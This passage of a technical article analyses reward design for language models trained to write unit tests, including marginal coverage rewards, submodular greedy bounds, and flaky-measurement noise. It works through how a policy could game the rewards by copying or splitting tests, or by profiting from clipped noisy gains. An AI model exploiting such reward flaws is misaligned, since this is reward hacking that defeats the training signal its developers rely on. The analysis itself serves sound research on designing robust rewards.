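The same curve would do harm if each snippet held only one of the five tests. A earns six times as much as E under the linear reward and about 14 times as much under the exponential one, which would push the model even more toward repeating A. This matters in practice because CVeDRL, like CURE, is used to choose between programs, which involves writing many snippets for each problem. The training reward scores each snippet separately, so it can't discourage two snippets from checking the same thing. In CVeDRL's experiments, the accuracy of the choice improved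 little between about ten tests and 100. Overlap between snippets could explain this, but so could the first ten tests already catching most of the wrong programs.

Within a snippet, the change seems to have helped. Shi and colleagues trained versions with and without the exponential curve, leaving the rest of the reward in place:

| Benchmark | Exponential curve | Branch coverage | Assertions per snippet | Tests that crash |
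|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | no | 92.14% | 3.47 | 4.86% |
| MBPP+ | yes | 97.37% | 3.13 | 0.53% |
| HumanEval+ | no | 94.55% | 3.88 | 2.81% |
| HumanEval+ | yes | 97.53% | 2.41 | 1.27% |

Coverage rose while the number of assertions fell, which is the opposite of bloat, though part of the rise may come from fewer crashes. The assertion count is also only indirect evidence about redundancy. A model could write fewer assertions by dropping repeats or by checking less of what the code does, and branch coverage doesn't show which happened.

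Shi and colleagues suggest that the model writes fewer assertions because each one could make the whole snippet fail. If every assertion has an independent 95% chance of being right, a snippet with three passes 86% of the time and a snippet with six passes 74% of the time. With full coverage and the basic penalty of 1.5 for a wrong value, the expected reward falls from 0.64 with three assertions to 0.34 with six. This risk discourages near-duplicates such as B, whose expected value the model has to work out separately, but not exact copies, which pass whenever the original assertion passes.

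## Does paying only for new coverage or new kills stop the duplication?

When the training program scores every test separately, a copy gets as much reward as the original. A marginal reward, which counts only what each test adds to the tests before it, removes the reason to copy because a duplicate adds nothing. But it doesn't penalize useless tests either, so a model can keep adding tests on the chance that one of them finds something new.

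### The gains add up to the value of the suite

Suppose a model writes the tests t₁, t₂, …, t_K in that order, and let Sᵢ be the suite after the first i of them. The marginal reward of test i is

rᵢ = v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁).

If v counts the branches of `postage`, the tests A, B and C now earn 6, 0 and 1 points instead of 6 each. A, D and E earn 6, 3 and 1. The totals are 7 and 10, exactly the number of branches each suite covers. This holds for any suite, because every value except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

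r₁ + … + r_K = v(S_K) − v(∅) = v(S_K).

Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on submodular optimization*, compares this identity to the fundamental theorem of calculus, in which small changes along an interval add up to the total change. The order of the tests affects each test's reward but not the total.

Because the marginal rewards add up to the suite-level reward, a training program that gives every test the sum is using the suite-level reward again, and B shares the credit for what D and E achieved. The marginal reward provides extra information only if each test is trained on its own share.

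One way to do this is to sample several candidates for the next test, all starting from the same suite, and compare them with one another. For the model in the earlier example, the average reward is 0.9 if the suite already contains A, and the pushes are as follows.

| Next test | Probability | New branches | Advantage | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 40% | 0 | −0.9 | −0.36 |
| B | 10% | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09 |
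| C | 10% | 1 | +0.1 | +0.01 |
| D | 20% | 3 | +2.1 | +0.42 |
| E | 20% | 1 | +0.1 | +0.02 |

Scoring tests separately made A more likely and D less likely. The marginal reward now raises D's probability the most and lowers A's the most. But when the suite is still empty, the marginal reward equals the separate score, so it makes A more likely, as before. The model can learn both preferences only if its prompt shows what the suite already contains.

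The marginal reward doesn't help the model find a test it rarely writes. Once the suite contains A and D, only E earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from a group of candidates without E. But when E appears, it is the best candidate in its group, whereas separate scoring would usually have made the model less likely to write it.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy bound

Coverage is submodular because a new test that adds a branch to a suite would also add it to any smaller suite inside that one. If no test in the larger suite runs the branch, no test in the smaller one does either. The same proof works for kills, with mutants in place of branches, and it still works if some branches or mutants count for more than others, as long as no weight is negative.

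The proof assumes that a test runs the same branches whatever else is in the suite. This can fail when the code uses a cache, since a test may reach the branch that reads stored results only because an earlier test stored one. The two tests then cover more together than the sum of what each covers alone, like the milk and coffee in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022), which are worth more together than apart. Wang and colleagues, who built *TestDecision* on the submodularity of coverage, rule this out by assuming that results never vary and that test order doesn't matter.

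Submodularity is useful because finding the best suite of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty suite and repeatedly adds the test with the largest marginal gain. If the function is submodular and never falls when a test is added, K greedy choices reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best suite of K tests. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, note that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

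The proof, which Alexanderian sets out in full, follows the gap between the greedy suite and the best one. Adding all K tests of the best suite would close the gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of those tests would close 1/K of it if added right away, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that test. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/K of the gap. After K steps, the remaining gap is at most

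(1 − 1/K)^K ≤ 1/e

of the best suite's value.

For three tests of `postage`, the guarantee is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, which means at least eight of the ten branches. The actual result depends on how the greedy algorithm breaks a tie at the first step, where A, B and C each cover six branches. If it picks A first, it then adds D for three more branches and E for the last one, covering all ten. If it picks C first, D adds only branches 8 and 9, because C has already covered branch 7. The third test can then add either branch 6 or branch 10 but not both, so the suite covers nine. Both results meet the guarantee, which holds however the algorithm breaks ties.

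A fourth test completes the second suite but makes C redundant. In the order C, D, A, E, the tests earn 6, 2, 1 and 1. C earns the most, yet the other three cover every branch, because A runs branches 1 to 5 and D runs branch 7. A marginal reward compares each test only with earlier ones, so it doesn't account for later tests making an earlier one unnecessary.

The guarantee is also harder to apply to a language model than to an algorithm that can check every candidate. It requires a truly best choice at each step, and a model writes a test without knowing whether a better one exists. Goundan and Schulz extend the bound to choices that are only approximately best. If each choice achieves at least a fraction α of the largest available gain, the guarantee becomes

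1 − e^(−α).

With α = ½, this is only 39%. *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (2016), a paper on routing robots, extends the bound to L approximate choices compared with the best K items, with a guarantee of 1 − e^(−αL/K). At α = ½, a greedy method therefore needs twice as many tests to get back to 63%, so a model that makes weaker choices has to write a longer suite for the same guarantee.

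Even these weaker bounds require a minimum α at every step, and a test that crashes has an α of zero. But the argument also works with an average α. If a model writes the best possible test two thirds of the time and a useless one otherwise, the expected value of its suite is at least 49% of the best possible value. *Submodular meets Structured* (2014) also allows each choice to fall short by a further fixed amount and subtracts the sum of these shortfalls from the guarantee. The bounds are a reason to train a model on marginal gain, but they guarantee nothing about a trained model until someone measures how close its choices come to the best.

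### TestDecision pays for uncovered lines

*TestDecision* trains a model on this step-by-step choice. Before each test, a tool runs the current suite and appends the comment `#uncovered` to every line that no test has reached. The model reads the marked code and writes one test. The tool adds the test to the suite and repeats the process until the suite has five tests.

The reward is the share of the remaining uncovered lines that the new test covers, provided the test is valid:

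r = (L_new − L_old)/(L_all − L_old) if the test passes, and 0 otherwise.

L_all is the number of lines in the function, and L_old and L_new are the numbers covered before and after the test. With branches instead of lines, A earns 6/10 in an empty suite, D then earns 3/4, and E earns 1/1 for the last branch. These rewards no longer add up to the final coverage, but multiplying the shares of remaining branches that each test leaves uncovered gives the final uncovered share: 0.4 × 0.25 × 0 = 0.

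The division makes late tests count for more in training. It doesn't change which of the eight candidates in a GRPO group is best, because they all start from the same suite. Without the division, the best possible test for the last branch would earn one point while the first test earned six, and the updates would mostly teach the model how to write the first tests in a suite.

A valid test that covers nothing new earns zero, the same as a test that crashes. Copying an existing test because it is likely to be valid therefore earns nothing, although it could earn a reward under UTRL's validity reward. A new test has a higher expected reward than a copy, even if it has only a small chance of being valid.

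The reward doesn't depend on how thoroughly a test checks the result. Wang and colleagues would have preferred to include mutants, but computing a mutation score took an average of 76.53 seconds, too long to do during training. They use the validity condition instead, reasoning that a test that doesn't run can't reveal a fault. But a test that asserts only `is not None` also satisfies the condition, and is less likely to fail than one with a stricter assertion. In a suite that contains A, B earns no reward, even though it is the only one of the five tests that catches the wrong surcharge threshold.

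Wang and colleagues trained their model on 70% of the functions in UnLeakedTestBench (ULT), the benchmark from their pilot study. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote 20 tests for each function, and a greedy algorithm sorted them by marginal gain. If the sorted suite covered more than 90% of the lines, the researchers replayed it test by test and saved the state before each one. This produced 8,396 starting points. From each one, the model writes its own tests and learns from the rewards instead of imitating GPT-5-mini's tests.

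The remaining 30% of ULT served for evaluation:

| Model | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Tests that run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.42% | 43.23% | 33.80% | 16.86% |
| with *TestDecision* | 69.69% | 65.87% | 57.13% | 67.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.05% | 41.05% | 27.04% | 13.48% |
| with *TestDecision* | 62.72% | 56.71% | 45.96% | 58.26% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 38.17% | 39.05% | 27.72% | 8.95% |
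| with *TestDecision* | 63.48% | 57.94% | 47.02% | 58.97% |

### Fewer repeats or fewer broken tests?

These gains are hard to interpret because training also raised the Qwen model's average number of working tests, from 0.8 out of five to 3.4 (last column). A suite with about four times as many working tests should kill more mutants even if the tests overlap as much as before.

The first test roughly separates the two effects, because it has no earlier tests to repeat. After one test, the trained Qwen model covers 58.27% of the lines, compared with 47.31% for the untrained one. That gap equals about 60% of the final difference in line coverage, and less redundancy can't explain it. The trained model may write more valid first tests, or choose ones that run more of the function.

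Tests two to five also add more line coverage after training, 11.4 percentage points compared with 4.1 before. From the third test to the fifth, the trained model gains 2.6 points and the untrained one 0.3. Some of the improvement must come from better targeting of uncovered lines, but some may come from tests that no longer crash before reaching them.

Wang and colleagues also tested partial versions of the method on the Qwen model. The first row below repeats the baseline, which uses the benchmark's own prompts.

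| Version | Line coverage | Mutation score | Tests that run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, benchmark's prompts | 51.42% | 33.80% | 16.86% |
| Untrained, with markers | 59.29% | 41.17% | 25.05% |
| Trained to imitate the sorted suites | 54.14% | 37.26% | 23.98% |
| Trained on the reward, without markers | 63.27% | 51.23% | 62.59% |
| Trained on the reward, with markers | 69.69% | 57.13% | 67.14% |

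The last two rows are the most useful comparison for redundancy, because the share of working tests changes little between them. Removing the markers and their instructions lowers the mutation score by 5.9 points. This is probably close to what the model gains from knowing which lines are still uncovered, although the small drop in working tests accounts for some of the difference. Even without that information, the trained model keeps three quarters of its improvement over the baseline.

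The second row qualifies the pilot study's finding that reports of uncovered code made little difference. Markers inside the code raised the untrained model's coverage by almost 8 points, so the form of the feedback seems to matter, though here too more of the tests worked. Imitation did worse than no training. It shows the model one good next test but not how much better that test is than the alternatives.

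None of the versions rewards validity alone, so the experiments support the method as a whole but leave uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the marginal reward for new lines. Comparing the method with a model rewarded only for writing working tests would show this.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems outside the training data, the trained Qwen model found 32.5% of the bugs in faulty solutions, up from 20.5%. The share of working tests rose from 36.4% to 57.7%. Both are relative increases of about 59%, so the increase in working tests could account for the whole improvement in bug detection.

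The results also suggest that rewarding line coverage can leave tests weaker at detecting faults. On ULT, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 covers 69.40% of the lines and *TestDecision*'s 7-billion-parameter Qwen model covers 69.69%, and their shares of working tests are also close. Yet GPT-5.2 kills 66.02% of the mutants and the Qwen model only 57.13%. The two models differ in many ways, but one would expect this gap if the reward depends on running a line and not on checking what it does.

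*TestDecision* also can't stop early, so it can make its five tests overlap less but can't write fewer of them. If the first three cover everything, it still writes the other two, and their reward is undefined because it divides by the number of uncovered lines, which is then zero.

### MIST-RL pays for new kills and charges for useless tests

*MIST-RL* leaves the number of tests to the model and uses mutants instead of lines. The training program goes through the tests in order and keeps a history of the mutants killed so far. With Δ as the weighted number of mutants that test t is the first to kill, its reward is

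- R_fail, a penalty, if the test fails on the reference implementation;
- −ρₜ if it passes but kills nothing new;
- αQ + βΔ if it kills at least one new mutant.

Q is a quality score that favours specific assertions, such as an exact comparison, over vague ones. Zhu and colleagues cap it so that a model can't raise it without limit by piling up assertions. The penalty for a useless test grows with its position in the suite:

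ρₜ = 0.5 · e^(t/10).

It is 0.55 for the first test, 0.82 for the fifth, 1.36 for the tenth and 3.69 for the twentieth. Finally, the program divides the sum of the rewards by the square root of the number of tests, so that a suite doesn't score high just because it is long.

Unlike *TestDecision*, *MIST-RL*'s published formula gives the whole suite one advantage. By the identity above, the rewards for new kills add up to β times the suite's weighted mutation score, the same as under a suite-level reward. *MIST-RL* therefore adds only the penalty, the quality bonus and the division to such a reward.

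Suppose every mutant of `postage` has a weight of 1, β is 3, and the quality bonus is left out. Tests B, D and E kill two, two and one new mutants and together earn 15 points, or 8.66 after division by √3. If the model also writes A after B, A kills nothing new, and a penalty of 0.61 lowers the total to 14.39, or 7.19 after division by √4. The division accounts for 1.16 of the 1.47 points lost, and the penalty for only 0.31.

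The paper describes the reward inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the training worked this way. A table of coefficients sets β to 3 and the penalty for a failing test to 1, while the pseudocode sets β to 1 and the penalty to 10, and doesn't divide by the square root of the length.

Zhu and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B, the model from their pilot, and compared it with the original:

| Benchmark | Model | Tests per suite | Tests that pass | Mutants killed |
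|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeRM-8B | 7.61 | 70.61% | 45.53% |
| HumanEval+ | *MIST-RL* | 6.14 | 74.86% | 74.03% |
| MBPP+ | CodeRM-8B | 6.55 | 72.67% | 61.08% |
| MBPP+ | *MIST-RL* | 5.17 | 77.54% | 70.27% |
| DS-1000 | CodeRM-8B | 7.37 | 62.47% | 49.08% |
| DS-1000 | *MIST-RL* | 5.78 | 68.12% | 57.90% |

This is better evidence of reduced redundancy than *TestDecision* provides. The suites became about a fifth shorter and killed more mutants, while the share of valid tests rose by only four to six points. More valid tests can't explain much of the improvement, because the trained model writes slightly fewer of them per suite. The suites may still have improved for a reason other than reduced redundancy, such as stricter assertions, which the quality score rewards directly.

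The gain was largest on HumanEval+, at 28.5 points compared with about 9 on the other two benchmarks, but the practical benefit there was small. When Zhu and colleagues used the tests to choose among 10 programs for each of the 164 problems, the share of correct choices rose from 45.73% to 48.78%, a difference of five problems. With 20 programs per problem, the difference was only two problems.

In one example from HumanEval+, the function checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant skips rotations by one place. CodeRM-8B's tests include a list that is already sorted and one that needs two rotations, and neither exposes the fault. The trained model's test uses [2, 1], which needs exactly one rotation, and kills the mutant. A single chosen example can't establish a trend, but it shows how a short test can catch a fault that longer ones miss.

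Two ablations on HumanEval+ separate the effect of the history from that of the penalty. Without the history, a test earns points for every mutant it kills, even those that earlier tests killed, so a copy of a good test counts as useful and escapes the penalty. Removing the history lowered the mutation score from 74.03% to 65.1%, which is still almost 20 points above CodeRM-8B. Roughly two thirds of the improvement on this benchmark therefore doesn't depend on rewarding only new kills, and seems to come from rewarding kills of any kind.

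The other ablation keeps the history but removes the penalty, which is the closest either method comes to rewarding only new kills. Zhu and colleagues report that the score stayed high, but the average suite grew from 6.14 tests to 14.20. The untrained CodeRM-8B averaged 7.61 tests, so training without the penalty nearly doubled suite size.

This result fits the pseudocode better than the formula with the square root. Without the penalty, a useless test would still have lowered the total under the formula, by 13% if it was the fourth in the suite, but would have left it unchanged under the pseudocode. The ablation doesn't show how many of the 14.20 tests were redundant, but a suite that more than doubles in length without a higher score is clearly bloated.

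### Small gains still pay

Even when every test adds something, a suite can grow through tests that add very little. Huang and colleagues point out that a model trained test by test can continue as long as another test brings some marginal gain. If a function has 200 mutants, a test that kills one more raises the mutation score by half a percentage point. A purely marginal reward is always higher with that test than without it, because nothing is deducted for the time needed to run, review and maintain the test.

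*MIST-RL*'s penalty doesn't apply to such tests, because they kill something new. It only discourages the model from writing a test when a new kill is uncertain. Suppose one new kill earns 3 points and the test is certain to be valid. Ignoring the division, a fifth test is worth writing if it has at least a 22% chance of killing one more mutant. The required chance rises to 31% for a tenth test and 55% for a twentieth. The growing penalty therefore ends the suite at a point that depends on how likely another kill is, not on how much that kill matters.

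Division by the square root of the length does set a minimum gain. If n tests have earned R points in total, another test raises the final score only if it earns more than

R · (√(1 + 1/n) − 1),

which is about half the average of the earlier tests. For B, D and E, with 15 points between them, a fourth test must earn more than 2.3 points, so one more kill at 3 points is still enough. The minimum also falls as weak tests bring down the average.

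The quality bonus has the opposite effect, because every test that kills something new earns it. Test D has a crate assertion, which kills M3, and a pallet assertion, which kills M3 and M4. As a single test, D earns one bonus and the reward for two kills. If the model writes the crate assertion as a separate test and puts it first, each test kills a new mutant, and the model gets two bonuses for the same assertions and kills. The crate test is then redundant by mutants, because the pallet test also kills M3.

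The general case compares one test that kills n mutants with n tests that kill one each. Let q = αQ be the bonus, equal for every test, and give every mutant a weight of 1. The single test earns q + nβ. The n tests earn n(q + β) before the division and √n(q + β) after it. Splitting pays if

√n(q + β) > q + nβ, which simplifies to q > √n · β.

With ten mutants, ten tests that kill one each earn a higher reward than one test that kills all ten if the bonus is more than √10, or about 3.2, times the reward per kill. For D, which has two mutants, the threshold is about 1.4 times the reward per kill.

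This failure follows from the formula, but nobody has observed it, and the published coefficients make it unlikely when the division applies. The quality score Q would have to exceed 190 with α = 0.05 and β = 3, or 63 with the pseudocode's β of 1. Zhu and colleagues don't give the scale of Q, but scores that high seem improbable for a capped measure of assertion quality.

Without the division, as in the pseudocode, the threshold disappears. Ten tests then always earn nine more bonuses than one test with the same kills, so any positive bonus favours splitting. The incentive is weak if Q is around 1, because nine bonuses add 0.45 points, less than half the reward for one kill. *MIST-RL*'s suites became shorter in training, so the penalty and the other parts of the reward evidently outweighed any advantage from splitting.

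Splitting a test is sometimes reasonable. If the crate price changes, separate tests show which of the two assertions failed, and programmers often prefer small tests for that reason. But the bonus rewards the model for the number of useful tests, whether or not splitting the checks helps anyone.

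## What happens when the measured gain is noisy?

A marginal reward should be zero for a duplicate test. In practice, the training program bases the reward on the measured gain, which is the difference in coverage its tools report between the suite with the test and the suite without it. If a line happens to run in the measurement with the test but not in the one without it, even an exact copy of an existing test appears to add coverage. The greedy guarantee behind *TestDecision* assumes that results never vary, so it doesn't account for these errors.

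### Why results vary between runs

`postage` depends only on its arguments, so each test runs the same branches every time. Larger programs also depend on clocks, threads, files and random numbers. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, but even a test that always passes can run different lines each time.

Timing is one cause of this noise. *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing* (Shi, Bell and Marinov, 2019) describes a Java class that waits for a task to finish. The body of its waiting loop runs only if the task is unfinished when the program first checks. Over ten runs, nine tests reached those lines at least once, but only four reached them every time. In another project, some code ran only when Java's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, happened to start during the tests.

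Random numbers can also send a test down a different path, and fixing the seed from which a program generates them doesn't always prevent this. *Test Flimsiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a quantum-computing library that became flaky despite a fixed seed when a mutant changed how the program built random circuits. In another project, a mutant made a sorted list depend on the order in which the file system returned its entries.

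Test order matters when one test uses data that another leaves behind. Mutants can make this worse by corrupting the shared data. In Python, order also matters for a simpler reason. Statements outside any function run only once per process, when the program first imports the file. If all tests share a process and the tool records coverage test by test, it credits those lines to whichever test runs first.

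Mutation testing needs a time limit because some mutants loop forever, and that limit can add noise. If the tool counts timeouts as kills, a run that is slow only because the machine is busy can count as a kill. *TestDecision* stops any run after three seconds, so a slow but valid test could earn no reward.

Fuzzers, which feed a program generated inputs and keep those that reach new code, have the same problem. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists process IDs, the clock, random numbers and shared files among the sources of variation. Timer interrupts and task switches can also make an old input seem to reach new code in *FuzzBox* (2025), a fuzzer for embedded devices.

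### How often measurements disagree

Shi, Bell and Marinov collected coverage 17 times for 30 open-source Java projects and saw no test fail. Parry and colleagues measured coverage 20 times in 28 Python projects and also ran the tests on 300 mutants of each project.

| What varied | 30 Java projects | 28 Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that at least one test covers inconsistently | 22% | – |
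| Tests that cover at least one statement inconsistently | 16% | – |
| Pairs of a test and a statement with inconsistent coverage | 6% | – |
| Pairs of a test and a mutated line it covers, with inconsistent coverage | – | 0.11% |
| Mutants with an unknown result | 4% | – |
| Pairs of a test and a mutant with an unknown result | 9% | – |
| Mutants that make a stable test flaky | – | 0.7% |

A result is unknown if the test reached the code in an earlier run but missed it in the run on the mutant. The Java projects' overall mutation score would have been 77.7% if all the unknown mutants had survived and 82.0% if the tests had killed them all. That 4.3-point gap is much larger than the differences that a reward for killing one more mutant depends on.

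The kill matrix is less reliable than the total score. One project had 302 mutant-test pairs with unknown outcomes but no unknown mutants, because other tests reliably killed the mutants in those pairs. A marginal reward depends on the individual entries in the matrix.

The 22% figure overstates how much a whole suite's coverage varies. It includes any statement that a single test covers inconsistently, even if another test covers it every time. The set-up may also have inflated the figure. The first run used the tool's normal mode and the other 16 isolated the tests in separate processes, so code that runs once per process would count as inconsistent.

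Parry and colleagues used the same set-up for all 20 coverage runs, which may explain part of the much lower Python figure. Variation also depends on the kind of program. Among the Java projects, coverage never varied in a URL filter, but it varied for 74% of the statements in one client-server system. Noise is therefore probably rare in training on small Python functions and more common in code that uses threads or a network. Fuzzing research also suggests that a few programs account for most of the noise. In *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023), one of ten programs, the compression tool bzip2, often took different paths on the same input.

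### How an error pays for a copy

Suppose the file that contains `postage` also reloads its price list in the background, and the reload is an eleventh branch. This branch is covered in a fraction q of all runs, regardless of which tests are in the suite. The training program measures coverage once before and once after the model adds a copy of A, and the two runs are independent.

| Reload before | Reload after | Probability | Measured gain | Gain with losses set to zero |
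|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | q(1 − q) | +1 | 1 |
| yes | no | q(1 − q) | −1 | 0 |
| same | same | 1 − 2q(1 − q) | 0 | 0 |

The measured gain averages zero because gains and losses are equally likely. But a program written on the assumption that coverage can't fall may clip the gain, replacing every negative value with zero. The copy then earns q(1 − q) on average, or 0.25 when the reload appears in half of all runs.

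Test E, which adds branch 10, still earns 1 on average. A missing reload can cancel E's gain but can't make it negative, so clipping never applies. But twenty copies of A earn 5 branches between them. Without clipping, their rewards would add up to the last measurement minus the first, which is at most one branch. With clipping, the program gives a reward each time the reload reappears and deducts nothing when it disappears.

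Noise in the measured gain can restore the incentive to copy that the marginal reward was meant to remove. If a copy earns 0.25, an attempt to cover one more branch needs more than a 25% chance of success to earn more. Only 17% of the untrained Qwen model's tests ran correctly in *TestDecision*'s evaluation, so a model at that level would earn more by copying. At q = 0.1, the required chance falls to 9%.

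The total depends on whether the program measures the old suite again at each step or keeps a cumulative record of everything that earlier runs reached. *Execution Divergence Graphs* (2026) describes such a record in fuzzers, which compare each run with a map of all the code transitions seen so far. Zhu and colleagues keep a similar record of killed mutants in *MIST-RL*. With a cumulative record, the reload can earn at most one branch, however many copies the model writes. At q = 0.1, twenty copies earn an average of 1.8 branches if the program measures the suite again each time and 0.8 if it keeps a record.

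A record also makes errors permanent. If a copy of A gets credit for the reload, a later test that triggers the reload on purpose gets none. If a program has many unstable branches, the generator can still be rewarded once for each.

*TestDecision* reruns the whole suite at each step. Its published formula does not clip negative gains, but Wang and colleagues assume that coverage never falls from one step to the next. Whether a duplicate test can earn a net reward therefore depends on how the code handles a measured drop in coverage.

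The way the program compares two reports can also have the same effect as clipping. *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution* (Hilton, Bell and Marinov, 2018) examines 7,816 builds of 47 projects and separates changes in the coverage percentage from changes in the set of covered statements, since the set can change while the percentage stays the same. Suppose there are ten independent branches like the reload, each appearing in half of all runs. A copy of A earns an average of 0.9 branches if the program subtracts the old total from the new one and clips the result. It earns an average of 2.5 if the program counts every branch that appears only in the new report, because losses no longer offset gains.

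### Small errors can have large effects

GRPO compares several candidates at once, so an error has more chances to produce a winner. Suppose q is 0.1 and the measurement of the old suite missed the reload. Each of eight redundant candidates has a 10% chance of seeming to cover it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

The update then reinforces that candidate over others that are just as useless. If all eight are equally likely to get a lucky measurement, these updates average out over many groups, but each one still moves the model in an arbitrary direction.

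*MIST-RL* increases the size of such updates by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of its group of eight. If seven rollouts earn nothing and one earns ε by mistake, the mean is ε/8 and the standard deviation is √7·ε/8. The lucky rollout's advantage is

(ε − ε/8) / (√7·ε/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the error only when the other seven rollouts tie. A tiny spurious gain then has as much influence as a large real one. If the rollouts really differ in quality, the standard deviation is larger and a small error matters less. The division therefore does most harm when the model already writes nearly the same tests every time.

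*TestDecision*'s formula only subtracts the mean, but its reward divides by the number of lines still uncovered. In a 100-line function, one line wrongly counted as newly covered adds 0.02 to the reward when the suite covers 50 lines, and 0.5 when it covers 98. Unstable lines also make up a growing share of the uncovered ones, because earlier tests will usually have covered the lines that run reliably.

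Using both divisions wouldn't compound the problem, because all candidates in a *TestDecision* group share the same number of uncovered lines, and dividing by the standard deviation would remove that common factor.

In *MIST-RL*, a spurious kill also turns the penalty for a redundant test into a reward. A fifth test is worth writing if it has a 22% chance of a new kill, and errors alone can produce that chance, for example when 25 mutants survive and each has a 1% chance of being spuriously killed. The cumulative record limits the damage because each mutant can earn a reward only once.

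These effects follow from the reward formulas and the assumption that errors are independent. No training study appears to have tested whether they increase duplication in practice. A study could test this by adding flakiness at a controlled rate during training and counting the duplicates. *FlakiMe* (2019), a platform for experiments on flaky tests, can add the flakiness.

### Learned predictors repeat their mistakes

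Running tests is slow, so *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the results. Given the code, the existing tests and one new test, the model predicts whether the new test will run correctly, increase coverage and increase the mutation score. One version evaluated all the samples in less than three hours, while building and running them took several days.

The best version, with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for mutation score. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into a number from 0 to 1. On a separate set of newer projects, with tests written by other language models, the F1 score for coverage was only 0.54 to 0.60, depending on the programming language.

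Bruches and colleagues also compared the predicted share of useful tests with the actual share. They call a test useful if it runs correctly and increases coverage or the mutation score.

| Model that wrote the tests | Language | Useful when run | Predicted useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Go | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | Java | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Python | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | all three | 36% | 33% |
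| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Python | 4% | 22% |

The overall figure for GPT-5 is close to the actual figure only because the errors in different languages cancel out. The predictor marked 22% of Gemini's Python tests as useful, but only 4% were, so at least four fifths of the tests it marked were not useful.

Unlike a flaky branch, a predictor usually makes the same error every time it scores the same test. If it scores a near-duplicate as useful, the duplicate earns a reward in every group, and neither averaging across groups nor rerunning the predictor removes the error. The training data may make such errors more likely, because for each generated example the researchers removed all the other generated tests, so the predictor was trained on few examples of repetition among them. They haven't yet used it to train a test generator, so it is unknown how much a policy would exploit these errors.

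TestCTRL, a comparison method in Wang and colleagues' study, uses prediction differently. It trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model, the value network, learns to estimate future reward. Standard PPO uses this estimate mainly as a baseline for judging each action, so an error in it does less direct harm than an error in the reward itself.

Wang and colleagues trained TestCTRL on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as *TestDecision*. TestCTRL covered 43.1% of the lines in their main benchmark, compared with 69.7% for *TestDecision*. They attribute the gap partly to the value network's estimates, which it makes without running the tests. But only 12% of TestCTRL's tests ran correctly, which could explain much of the gap. The comparison doesn't measure the value network's accuracy, so it can't show whether prediction errors led to more duplicates.

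### What it costs to reduce the noise

The easiest remedy for clipping is to let measured gains be negative. A copy of A then earns zero on average, although individual updates remain noisy. If the program keeps clipping, it can reduce the error in other ways, and the table shows what a copy of A would earn from the reload, on average, under each.

| Method | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One run before and one after | 0.090 | 0.250 |
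| Average of five runs before and five after | 0.065 | 0.123 |
| Five runs each; a branch counts if it appears in any | 0.242 | 0.030 |
| Pay only if the gain recurs when both suites run again | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| Exclude branches that vary in 20 trial runs | 0.011 | 0.000 |

Averaging repeated runs helps surprisingly little for the time it takes. If running tests and mutants takes 60% of training time, as it did for Huang and colleagues, five runs instead of one would make training about 3.4 times as long. Combining the runs can even make the results less consistent. A reload that appears in 10% of single runs appears at least once in 41% of five-run batches, so two batches disagree about it more often than two single runs do.

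Rerunning tests in the same order also can't fix an error caused by that order. Shi, Bell and Marinov reran tests that had missed the mutated code, and gradually isolated them from one another. Five reruns in the original setting resolved 56% of the unknown test-mutant pairs. The next run, which gave each mutant its own process, resolved another 18%. Together, reruns and isolation reduced the number of unknown mutants by 79.4%. The strictest setting, with a separate process for every test-mutant pair, was 52 times slower per pair than the original.

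Confirmation takes fewer runs because only tests with an apparent gain need another run. With eight redundant candidates and q at 0.1, it lowers the chance of a spurious winner from 57% to about 7%. It saves the fewest runs at the start of a suite, when most valid tests add coverage and so need a second run.

Excluding unstable branches requires trial runs before training starts. *FuzzBox* runs the program repeatedly on unchanged inputs and ignores any code that executes only some of the time. Twenty runs would expose a branch with q = 0.1 about 88% of the time, but one with q = 0.01 only 18% of the time. Exclusion also removes any reward the model would get for testing that code properly.

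Trial runs on the reference implementation can't reveal most of the flakiness that mutants cause. Parry and colleagues checked whether a test's inconsistent coverage of a line predicted that a mutant on that line would make the test flaky. Inconsistent coverage identified only 10% of the test-mutant pairs where this happened.

A minimum gain is easy to add but penalizes the wrong tests. If the program rewards only gains of two or more new branches, the reload alone earns nothing, but neither does E, the only test of an unknown kind.

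With a fixed kill matrix, two measurements of the same suite always agree. The program prepares one set of mutants for each function, runs each new test on all of them once, and calculates every marginal gain from the stored results. It never reruns the old tests, so their results can't change. Some stored results may still be wrong, however. If the matrix wrongly records that a test killed a mutant, a later test that really kills it can lose the credit.

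Shi, Bell and Marinov's tool catches some of these errors by recording whether a test executed the mutated code. If D seemed to kill M1, which changes the price of a light item, the tool would reject the kill because D contains no parcels and so never runs the mutated code. The check adds only one recorded call per mutant, but it can't detect a test that reaches the mutated code and then fails for an unrelated reason.

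## How can a reward credit overlapping tests and charge for suite size?

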